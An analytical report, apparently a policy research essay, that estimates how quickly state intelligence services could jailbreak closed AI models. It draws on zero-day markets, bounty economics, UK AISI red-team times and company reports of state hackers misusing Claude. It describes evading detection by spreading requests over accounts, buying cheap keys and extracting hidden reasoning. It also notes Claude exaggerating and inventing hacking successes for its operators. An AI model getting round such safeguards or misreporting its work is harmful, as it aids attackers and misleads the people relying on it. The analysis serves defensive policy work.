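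AI also makes hints more dangerous, so a secret that begins to leak is now likely to spread faster. According to the RAND study, experienced exploit developers could often find a flaw after hearing only which piece of code it was in. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw concerned, and whose AI agents found it before the fix was available.

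Few of the flaws that AI has discovered are known to have been exploited. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports July findings from the security company VulnCheck, one of whose researchers thought that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. The 1% includes only flaws whose exploitation somebody noticed, so it does not measure how many flaws intelligence services are using quietly.

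AI is probably shortening the life of zero-days in heavily searched software such as browsers. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody appears to have repeated RAND's measurement on a private stockpile since AI took over much of the searching. Intelligence services can use AI to replace the flaws they lose, so their stockpiles won't necessarily shrink.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

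Secret jailbreaks and secret software flaws both lose most of their value when the wrong person learns of them. Because of several differences between the two, a jailbreak of a closed model is likely to stay useful for less time than a software flaw.

An AI company can change its safeguards for every customer at once, whereas a software maker can only publish a fix and hope that people install it. Ablon and Bogart mention that nearly a million computers still had the Conficker worm six years after the fix came out. An intelligence service can therefore keep using a zero-day after it becomes public, against targets that haven't installed the fix, but may lose a jailbreak the same week it becomes public. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can force a fix on copies people have already downloaded. Jailbreaks of these models resemble the flaws that Ablon and Bogart call "immortal",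 which stay in a program for good because its maker no longer maintains the code.

Every use of a jailbreak on a closed model also leaves a record with the company that wants to stop it, whereas a software exploit runs on the victim's computer, where the maker of the flawed software usually sees nothing. Anthropic stores Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so when it learns of a new technique, it could search that traffic for earlier uses. An intelligence service is safest if it uses a good jailbreak rarely, but then it gains less from the jailbreak. The records don't help if nobody recognises the jailbreak in them, and a careful operator would spread the requests over many accounts.

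Models don't stay in service for long. BUSBY's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, which is longer than the four years ChatGPT has existed. Some of BUSBY's flaws disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons, without anyone noticing the flaw. A new model or a retrained classifier can accidentally stop a secret jailbreak from working in the same way. That doesn't always happen, since Grok 4.5 was no harder to jailbreak than its predecessor in most of the subjects FAR.AI tested.

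A software flaw usually belongs to one program, or to a few that share code, but a jailbreaking technique may work on models from several companies. An intelligence service can then keep using the technique on one company's model after another company has blocked it. However, anyone who attacks any of those models might rediscover the technique, and the companies can warn each other.

A jailbreak is less clearly defined than a software flaw, which sits in particular lines of code and disappears with a correct fix. Blocking one prompt can leave a model's underlying weakness open, so an intelligence service may still be able to use its secret version of a jailbreak after a public rediscovery.

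These differences suggest that a single secret jailbreak of a well-defended closed model will usually last for months rather than years. This is a judgement, and a technique that nobody else thinks of could last much longer. The skill of finding jailbreaks is more durable. Just as differential cryptanalysis was useful against many ciphers, a service that has learned to search for weaknesses in one company's classifiers can apply the same knowledge to the next version. BUSBY's researchers seem to have built exploits quickly for a similar reason. A service could therefore lose all its jailbreaks when a new model comes out and still be ahead of the public a few weeks later.

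A state service's lead in methods is unlikely to match the lead of 14 years or more in differential cryptanalysis, because many outsiders now work on the same problem and publish their findings. GCHQ's lead of four to six years in public-key cryptography also seems too long for a field in which the leading models of 2022 are obsolete. However, services may have methods that nobody outside has imagined, and the historical record is a poor guide to those because of selection bias.

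No systematic data on the rediscovery rate for jailbreaks appear to be public. A researcher building a safety tool in 2025 and the hobbyist Pliny the Liberator independently arrived at jailbreaks that share a basic idea. This shows that rediscovery happens, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

AI companies could estimate the rate from records they already have. A company that runs a bounty programme could count how often two hunters submit the same technique before it has fixed the weakness, as Herr and colleagues did for software. It would first have to decide when two prompts count as the same technique. Because the data would come from bounty hunters, the estimate would probably be too high for an intelligence service that uses unusual methods. A company could measure secret use more directly by searching its stored traffic each time it learns of a new jailbreak, and recording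 how often somebody had used the technique before the finder reported it.

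## What vulnerability markets reveal about buyers and sellers

Intelligence services keep their zero-days secret, but they buy some from private sellers, and a few of the prices are public. A price gives an analyst a rough idea of how hard a product is to break into and how badly someone wants to. Prices are much less useful for estimating how many flaws a state holds. For jailbreaks, the best-known prices are the bounties AI companies offer, which may be far below what a state would pay.

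### From private sales to price lists

In the mid-2000s, people with a zero-day to sell had to find a buyer through friends. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes two attempts. In one, Miller, who had worked for the NSA, found a flaw in a common Linux program in 2005, and a friend offered it to government agencies for a 10% cut. One buyer offered $10,000. Another accepted Miller's price of $80,000 so quickly that he thought he had asked for too little. That deal depended on the exploit working against a particular version of Linux. Miller waited more than two weeks, then settled for $50,000 without the condition.

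The other sale failed. In January 2007, Miller helped an acquaintance try to sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint. They had agreed on a price of $12,000 with a security company when Miller learned that Microsoft had already fixed it. Only 24 days had passed since the flaw was discovered.

A zero-day is hard to sell. The seller can't prove it is real without revealing it, and even a vague description may let the buyer find the flaw without paying. The buyer also can't be sure the seller won't sell it again. Neither side knew the going rate, and the estimates Miller collected would have supported any price from $5,000 to $250,000 for a flaw in Internet Explorer.

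Brokers made it easier for buyers and sellers to find each other, and from 2015 some advertised what they would pay. Zerodium was the first to publish a full price chart, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* (2026). Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, and Operation Zero, in Russia, later made public offers too. The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Publishes Prices for Zero-Day Exploits*, its later reports on all three brokers, and Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market* (2019).

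| Date | Broker | Target | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $500,000 |
| 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android phone | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone | $2 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android phone | $2.5 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android phone | $20 million |
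| 2024 | Crowdfense | Phone, by text message | $9 million |
| March 2025 | Operation Zero | Telegram, a messaging service | $4 million |

The highest prices are for exploits that take over a phone completely, usually without the owner clicking on anything. They generally combine several flaws, so they cost more than a single flaw would.

### Advertised and paid prices

A price list is an advertisement, and brokers may pay more or less than they advertise. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that its prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list. The firm may have meant the prices it charged customers, whereas Zerodium lists what it pays finders, so part of the gap could be a broker's margin. The firm could also have been exaggerating, as other people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that sellers often do when speaking to anyone who might publish their prices.

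Most sales to governments were much smaller than the headline offers. Ablon and Bogart put them at $50,000 to $100,000, with some reaching $300,000 and very few reaching $1 million. Zerodium's account of its spending fits these figures. It told Fortune that it was spending $400,000 to $600,000 a month on flaws, apart from a special offer for iPhone exploits (Hackett, 2015). That would have paid for about one exploit a month at the top price on its first list, or four to 12 at the prices Ablon and Bogart found typical.

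Contest prizes are more reliable because the organisers pay them in public after watching the exploit work. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, reports that one October event paid out more than $1.2 million. TrendAI, whose bounty programme runs the contest, calculates that the broker Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times as much as the contest for taking over a phone. Contest winners accept less partly because they get public credit. The organisers pass the flaw to the manufacturer to fix, whereas a broker's customers pay for a flaw that stays secret and an exploit that works reliably.

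### From price to capability

A high price can mean that few people are able to produce an exploit. Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour cost of a typical exploit at about $30,000, assuming a developer on $150,000 a year, overheads of 40%, a month to find the flaw and 22 days to write the exploit. The estimate leaves out equipment and failed searches. At the same rate, the $5 million that Crowdfense offers for an Android exploit would pay for about 24 developers for a year. A service that pays this much presumably expects its own staff to need more time than that, or can't wait for them.

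The price an intelligence service will pay also depends on its next best method. If it could get the same messages by bribing a phone company employee for $100,000, it would have little reason to spend millions on an exploit. The amount a state is willing to pay is therefore a hint about what it can't easily do by other means. But a service in a hurry may pay a lot for something it could have built itself.

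Competition among sellers pushes the price down. Errata Security (2017), a security company's blog, argues that if a government badly needs a flaw but offers only $100,000, somebody else is probably selling one too. In 2019, Zerodium paid less for iPhone exploits than for Android ones. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, attributed this to supply, telling Vice that there were so many iPhone exploits that the company was refusing some. A buyer has an interest in telling sellers that the market is full, but the director of Crowdfense agreed that supply had grown. He added that not all the new exploits were good enough for intelligence work, and that some important people were switching to Android, which raised demand for Android exploits.

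The same price change can thus have several causes. 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* (2023) attributes higher prices for attacks on WhatsApp both to better phone security, which makes exploits scarcer, and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which increased demand for them. An analyst who reads every price rise as a sign of stronger defences will sometimes mistake higher demand for better security.

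A flaw can sell for a low price and still be useful. Crowdfense offers up to $100,000 for exploits against Cisco and Fortinet equipment, which many organisations use to guard the edge of their networks. TrendAI considers these exploits underpriced, since one can open hundreds of networks. The simpler explanation is that they are easier to find than phone exploits. If so, the low price is bad for defenders, because many states can afford such useful exploits.

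Buying an exploit is also only part of the expense. RAND estimated that JCW, an American cyber weapons programme, would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five weapons working, or $5 million to $15 million a year for each weapon. A small state might buy one exploit and then be unable to replace it after the next software update.

Prices can't show how many flaws a state holds, even when its total spending is known. Ablon and Bogart cite a news report that the US government spent $25 million on exploits in 2013. That would have bought 500 exploits at $50,000 each, or 25 at $1 million each. Neither figure includes flaws that government staff found themselves or excludes those that software makers had since fixed. Sellers can also supply one flaw to several customers. Antipov (2026), in *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть*, reports on an iPhone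 flaw that its finders wanted to rent out and had not reported to Apple. Counting each such deal as a separate flaw would overstate how many are in circulation.

### Flaws that states get without bidding

States can also get flaws by law, through contests or from insiders, and an analyst who watches only the brokers will miss all three.

Chinese law lets the government learn of hardware and software flaws before a fix exists. Regulations in force since 1 September 2021 require makers of these products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. They also forbid people to give an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. In November 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the Log4Shell flaw to the American foundation that maintains the affected software. The following month, the ministry suspended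 a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. According to Chinese media, it did so because the business had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly.

The regulations don't say that intelligence services may use the reports. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the regulations had contributed to Chinese groups using more zero-days, though other changes could explain the increase. TrendAI found archived prices from Nvwa, a Chinese programme that advertised for flaws in 2020, but notes that regulation has since pushed most such programmes out of public view.

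In November 2018 Qixun Zhao, a researcher at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, won $200,000 at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest in Chengdu, for an exploit that took over an iPhone. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that hackers working for the Chinese government had used the exploit to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, before Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019. The exploit broker Zerodium had been advertising up to $1.5 million for its most valued iPhone exploits, so the prize was a poor measure of the exploit's value.

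The best-documented insider case is that of Peter Williams, the Australian former general manager of Trenchant, the exploit-writing subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Lawfare reports that he previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) describes how he stole at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker. The company had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Williams kept dealing with the broker even after the FBI had interviewed him about the thefts.

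The former general manager's contracts were worth up to $4 million, including payments for later support, but he received $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per component. The department's earlier announcement, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* (2025), puts the company's loss at more than $35 million. The broker thus got years of skilled work for a small fraction of its value to the company.

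The Justice Department did not name the broker, but Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) links the case to Operation Zero, which the US Treasury sanctioned on the day of the sentencing. Hansen, reporting for MeriTalk, writes that the broker sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom the Treasury did not identify. The Russian government is one of Operation Zero's customers, so it may have received the tools, but the announcements don't establish that it did.

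An analyst who judged Russia's abilities in 2022 by the skill of its own exploit writers could soon have been wrong, because a single insider can supply tools that a state's own staff could not have written. Operation Zero's advertised prices would not have helped the analyst detect this. The broker was publicly offering up to $20 million for phone exploits during the years it paid Williams $1.3 million.

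### What jailbreaks cost

Anthropic's largest bounty for a universal jailbreak is $35,000, less than the $50,000 that Crowdfense offers for an exploit against an ordinary home router. This doesn't show that a universal jailbreak is easier to produce, because an AI company sets its bounty without having to outbid anyone and pays to fix a weakness, while a broker pays to keep one open. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, also buys jailbreaks so that they can be fixed, and reports them to the companies that made the models.

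Hackers give some jailbreaks away. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a criminal known as Trim who posted six techniques for jailbreaking Claude Opus models on a Russian-language forum in March 2026. By June, Trim was marketing an automated hacking tool with the jailbreaks built in. The claims about how well the free techniques worked were Trim's own. The techniques are also not evidence about Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards.

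Trim also reported paying a reseller $4 for a key that lets software use Claude. Google has described a wider trade in which middlemen supply anonymous access to premium AI models and attackers open accounts automatically, partly by abusing free trials. If keys cost $4, a state could replace 1,000 blocked accounts for $4,000. Closing accounts would then cost an attacker little money, though it might still interrupt a long operation and would give the company another chance to notice a pattern.

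It is harder to tell whether brokers sell jailbreaks to governments. The Crowdfense and Zerodium prices that TrendAI reproduces cover phones, computers, network equipment and business software, but no AI models. Private deals would not appear on such lists. Hackread's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Over Stolen US Cyber Tools* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury, the broker Operation Zero had sought ways to extract the private data of people who use AI systems. Spying on users in this way doesn't require getting a model to do forbidden work.

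A state might also buy something made with a jailbreak rather than the jailbreak itself. Anthropic (2026) lists commercial spyware vendors among those it caught misusing its models. A vendor that uses a jailbroken model to write better spyware can sell the spyware and keep the technique, much as Trim sold a tool. The customer then gets some of the jailbreak's benefit, though the jailbreak itself is never offered for sale.

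China's reporting rules are unlikely to supply its government with jailbreaks of American models. The 2021 regulations refer to hardware and software but do not mention AI models, and it is uncertain whether officials would treat a jailbreak as a product flaw. Even if they did, the product's maker has the duty to report it. The ministry might therefore receive jailbreaks of Chinese models, but Chinese intelligence services need those least.

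### Whether an unclaimed bounty means a strong safeguard

If a company offers $35,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims the money, the safeguard may be strong, or the search may cost more than $35,000. Ablon and Bogart's figures for an exploit developer come to about $100 an hour. At that rate, the bounty covers 350 hours of work, or about nine weeks for one person. Anthropic's public contest of February 2025 produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which would cost about $370,000 in professional wages. A professional who expected the search to take that long would not try for the bounty, but an intelligence service could easily afford the search.

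Experts might have needed far fewer hours, and many hunters work for less than professional wages. In Anthropic's earlier contest, the top prize came to about $5 per hour the entrants spent. Curiosity and the hope of public credit can make up for low pay, but a non-disclosure agreement prevents hunters from getting that credit.

Even if somebody finds a jailbreak, the company may not hear of it. Let *f* be the chance that someone outside the company finds a jailbreak if the safeguard is weak, and *c* the chance that the finder claims the bounty. Then

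P(unclaimed, if the safeguard is weak) = 1 − *f* × *c*

Suppose an analyst starts by thinking a safeguard is as likely to be strong as weak, that nobody could break a strong one, and that *f* is 80%. If 90% of finders would claim the bounty, an unclaimed bounty raises the chance that the safeguard is strong from 50% to 78%. If only 30% would claim it, the chance rises to 57%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the strength of an unclaimed bounty as evidence depends on whether finders come forward.

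Many researchers who find jailbreaks would probably not report them to the company concerned. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a user who said that OpenAI's bounty for biology-related jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 was "very much within my areas of interest" but that signing a non-disclosure agreement was a lot to ask. Some programmes run for only a month or two. Researchers may also fear breaking a company's usage rules by testing at all, and the company alone decides whether a submission deserves the money. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, which offers no bounty for jailbreaks, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

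Rival buyers could reduce claims further. *Google and Microsoft can't outbid the US govt* (Cluley, 2012) reports a talk in which Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, argued that software companies would never win a bidding war with the NSA. Today's AI companies could afford to match most of the prices above, but they may not choose to. Anthropic has warned that unless reporting jailbreaks pays well, a malicious researcher might sell one on the black market.

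A company could learn more by raising the bounty in steps until someone claims it. The bounty that gets claimed would be a rough estimate of what it costs to find a jailbreak, at least for people willing to sell to the company. Hunters might wait for a higher price, but each would risk losing the money to someone faster. The company would learn still more if it let anyone enter and published the hours entrants spent. An intelligence service with a working jailbreak would probably not claim the bounty at any price, because the company would then fix the weakness.

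## Checking the estimate against government testers and detected operations

Published jailbreaks, past secrets and market prices are indirect evidence of what a state can do with an AI model. An analyst can check an estimate built on them against two more direct kinds of evidence, the UK AI Security Institute's own attacks on leading models and AI companies' reports of state hackers they caught using their models. The institute's results suggest that a skilled state team can jailbreak most models within hours, at least with the companies' help. The hackers that companies have caught used much simpler methods, on models with weaker safeguards.

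### How quickly the UK institute breaks models

The UK AI Security Institute judges a safeguard mainly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a measure Davies calls rough. The table combines times from his talk and the institute's trends report with a 2026 result from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Model | Forbidden subject | Expert time needed |
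|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024 or 2025 | Biology | 10 minutes, with a known public attack |
| A model released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours, with a new attack |
| A single model tested on several subjects | Biology | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |

An estimate for one subject can therefore be wrong by a factor of 30 when applied to another subject on the same model. Davies's team also found differences between companies, needing about 30 minutes for some recent models and about five hours for others.

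More capable models are not reliably harder to break. When the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes most of the improvement to the money and effort that companies put into safeguards for particular subjects. An analyst should therefore look at what safeguards a model has, and for which subjects, before estimating how long a state would need to break it.

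The GPT-5.5 result is a useful check on public searches. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including multi-step tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI supplied the requests. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for the model, but OpenAI had updated its safeguards several times by then, so FAR.AI probably faced stronger ones. A configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version of the safeguards worked.

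The next model, GPT-5.6, followed a similar pattern. Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's own account that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbroken model appeared to do as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill, so the jailbreaks gave access to its full abilities. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 came with no such evidence. OpenAI fixed the attacks it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI then found nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol, and an analyst who relied on that result alone would have underestimated what a state team could do.

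In February 2026, UK AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Fable 5 is the main exception so far, since the institute found no universal jailbreak in its brief first round of testing. OpenAI's newer models may also be harder to break. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, these tests can only include jailbreaks that OpenAI already has, and the institute's record suggests that new ones are harder to stop.

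### Whether a foreign service could do the same

These results are direct evidence of what the British government can do, because a British government body did the work. They may overestimate or underestimate what a hostile service can do.

The institute has help that no hostile service would get. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased prototypes of safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and internal guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that they could attack the rest separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found universal jailbreaks tailored to the company's defences, which would be much harder to find from outside. A foreign service would lose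 accounts as the company noticed its attempts. Work that took the institute seven hours could easily take such a service several weeks.

A company could measure this difference by having two equally skilled teams work on the same model, one with inside help and the other with ordinary accounts that the company closes when it detects misuse. Analysts could then use the ratio of the two teams' times to convert the institute's hours into an estimate for an outsider. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

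In other respects, the institute is weaker than a large intelligence service. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. That budget also pays for research on chemistry, persuasion, emotional dependence on chatbots and much else. A large service could spend more than the institute's whole budget on attacking a single company's models.

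The institute also works within the law and with the companies' consent, while a hostile service can buy stolen accounts, recruit an employee or try to copy the model's files. A hostile service can also keep every jailbreak it finds, whereas the institute reports its own so that companies can fix them, and then has to start again. The institute's times are therefore probably shorter than a foreign service would need for its first jailbreak of a well-defended model, and they are a poor guide to how many jailbreaks it could accumulate in a year.

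### What American government testers no longer publish

The week Anthropic released Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, and CAISI would keep testing models internally.

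Later evidence supports most of this. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). One of them, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly helped to order the pause. In his letter, Budd (2026) argues that published research helps the companies that build models and the people who design tests for them. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce secretary asking him to justify blocking the reports. In November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

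The halt was not complete. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They compared its hacking skills with those of American models whose safeguards they had switched off, so the results do not show how hard those safeguards are to bypass.

Some secrecy may be justified, because a report that a model is easy to jailbreak shows attackers where to look. But secrecy also means an analyst can infer less from the absence of a critical CAISI report. Before June 2026, that absence was weak evidence that a model's safeguards had held up. Now it is hardly evidence at all, because CAISI could have found a universal jailbreak in every leading model without the public knowing.

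The public now depends more on what companies choose to pass on, and companies have more reason to pass on praise than criticism. Anthropic published CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards. But companies sometimes publish bad news too, as OpenAI did when it disclosed the UK institute's successes against GPT-5.6. Outsiders also know little about how the American tests work. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused to give a non-profit key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement in September that followed a lawsuit.

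### State operations that Anthropic caught

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. In September 2025 the company discovered that the group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

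Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to break in, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The group relied mainly on free, publicly available hacking tools. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

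The group got past Claude's refusal training with a false pretext, which took little technical skill. Amazon's researchers used the same general kind of bypass on Fable 5 nine months later. American officials concluded that adversaries could repeat Amazon's jailbreak, and they could have cited this Chinese group, which had already done something similar to an older model. The pretext worked only for a time, because the sustained activity alerted Anthropic, which took ten days to map the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

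Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, which the company links to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. Anthropic does not describe any jailbreak in this case. The hackers may not have needed one, or Anthropic may have left it out.

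In a smaller case, a state-directed Russian operator was using Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources, which presumably took less effort than looking for a jailbreak.

None of the hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used Fable or Mythos models, and by February Google had not seen state-backed groups attack the leading models directly. The operations caught so far show that states can get useful hacking work out of moderately defended models, but they are not evidence that any state has beaten the strongest safeguards.

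### Whether sophistication still identifies a state

Investigators used to treat a skilful, wide-ranging attack as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic now argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI does work that once required a skilled team. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* made this its main point.

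Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and the companies that supply their software. Using stolen keys to Claude for a month, the activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The state-backed GTG-1002 had only a handful of confirmed break-ins among about 30 targets. The targets differed in difficulty, so the comparison does not show that the activist was more skilled, but an investigator could not have identified the state-backed operation from these numbers alone.

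Anthropic suggests that attackers' intentions are now a better guide, but intentions can be ambiguous too. Another operation, GTG-10007, involved Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates. They collected material on foreign armed forces that would interest the Chinese government, and scouted foreign government networks. But they concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which would be odd for a Chinese espionage service. One of the hackers was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. They might have been contractors, or ambitious students building a portfolio.

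The same group used Claude to search for flaws in network equipment, and one automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The private group that Ablon and Bogart studied acquired about 15 exploits a year. The figures are not equivalent, because many of the students' finds may have been false alarms or hard to exploit. Still, a small team can now search at a pace that once required a specialist organisation, and a state with the same tools can presumably do at least as well.

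This strengthens the inference for small states. A poor country's intelligence service may have no expert jailbreakers, but it can probably match one activist with stolen keys. The inference about powerful states changes less, because Anthropic's argument is about attackers it caught, all of whom used familiar kinds of attack. Skill still matters for defeating strong safeguards. The UK institute's experts took seven hours to develop one attack, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one.

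### Mass copying as evidence of access

Chinese AI companies provide the best evidence that a foreign organisation can use a closed American model on a large scale, even when the model's maker tries to keep it out. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has caught seven of them collecting Claude's answers, without permission, to train their own models. It published the following totals for five of them.

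| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These figures come from a competitor with an interest in the dispute. CyberScoop reports that the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA have also accused Chinese companies of systematic copying, though the agencies may have relied partly on data from the American companies.

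Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, spread over more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. At that rate, the 66,374 attempts on Fable 5 in the study of three Claude models would have taken about half an hour. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. An intelligence service searching for a jailbreak would need far less traffic and could hide it more easily.

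These companies are not the Chinese state and appear to have commercial motives, but a state could buy access from the same middlemen. The middlemen use false identities or stolen payment cards and sell to several customers at once. Some of the accounts behind Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Some state users reached Claude without knowing it. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a single person, believing that Moonshot's model would analyse it. Another was handling data from a Russian defence agency. Anthropic could mistake such traffic for a state's deliberate use of Claude.

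Most of the copying needed no jailbreak, because it involved ordinary tasks such as programming that Claude does for any customer. But the companies also wanted Claude's private reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Most failed, and the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. It tested eight times as many requests as the 1,500 attacks FAR.AI tried, and the public knows about the search only because Anthropic caught it. A state could search for jailbreaks the same way.

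Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of one of Anthropic's Fable models but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they thought these had weaker safeguards. This is some of the best public evidence that strong safeguards can deter a well-funded opponent. But Zhipu had easier alternatives, so its decision to give up doesn't show that more effort would have failed.

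### Why caught operations look simple

States have little reason to jailbreak Fable 5 when Opus is good enough, so detected operations show only how much effort those tasks took. A state would be more likely to use its best jailbreak on an important task that required the strongest model.

The most sophisticated operations are the hardest to catch. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because its activity was sustained, and a slower group might have escaped attention. If ten state operations used new, carefully hidden jailbreaks, and a company had a one in ten chance of catching each, it would miss all ten about 35% of the time. The one in ten figure is invented, but a fair number of sophisticated bypasses could exist even if the record contains only simple ones.

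Each company also sees only the activity on its own service. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to hold conversations and other companies' models to make images and suggest replies. If a state divided an attack this way, each company would see only a fragment, which might look harmless. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing what they find, as Anthropic did in the dating-app case.

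Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones, so its report can't show how common state misuse is. But a state caught using a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 would have been among the most notable cases of the year, so the absence of such a case from the report suggests that Anthropic had not caught one by August 2026. The company may instead have kept a case secret while it fixed the weakness or because a government asked it to.

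States can also avoid the companies' monitoring by running open-weight models on their own computers. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack networks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for about 20 of them. In July 2026, a state with Kimi K3 could therefore attack small, poorly defended networks without a jailbreak or any American company seeing it. It had more reason to jailbreak an American model for harder targets.

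## Lessons from intelligence estimates of foreign weapons

Intelligence agencies have long had to judge foreign weapons from partial evidence. Governments have declassified many of those judgements, so anyone can compare them with what turned out to be true. American analysts expected far too many Soviet missiles around 1960 and largely missed the Soviet biological weapons programme. They underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimated them before the 2003 invasion.

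| Subject | Estimate | What was true | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet long-range missiles in mid-1961 | 140 to 200 ready to launch | About four, apart from the test range | Analysts worked out what Soviet planners ought to want |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1965 | No firm evidence of an offensive programme | The programme existed and later employed about 65,000 people | They treated missing evidence as a sign of absence |
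| Iraqi weapons before 1991 | Too low | Advanced nuclear work and a germ-weapons programme | Civilian cover hid the work |
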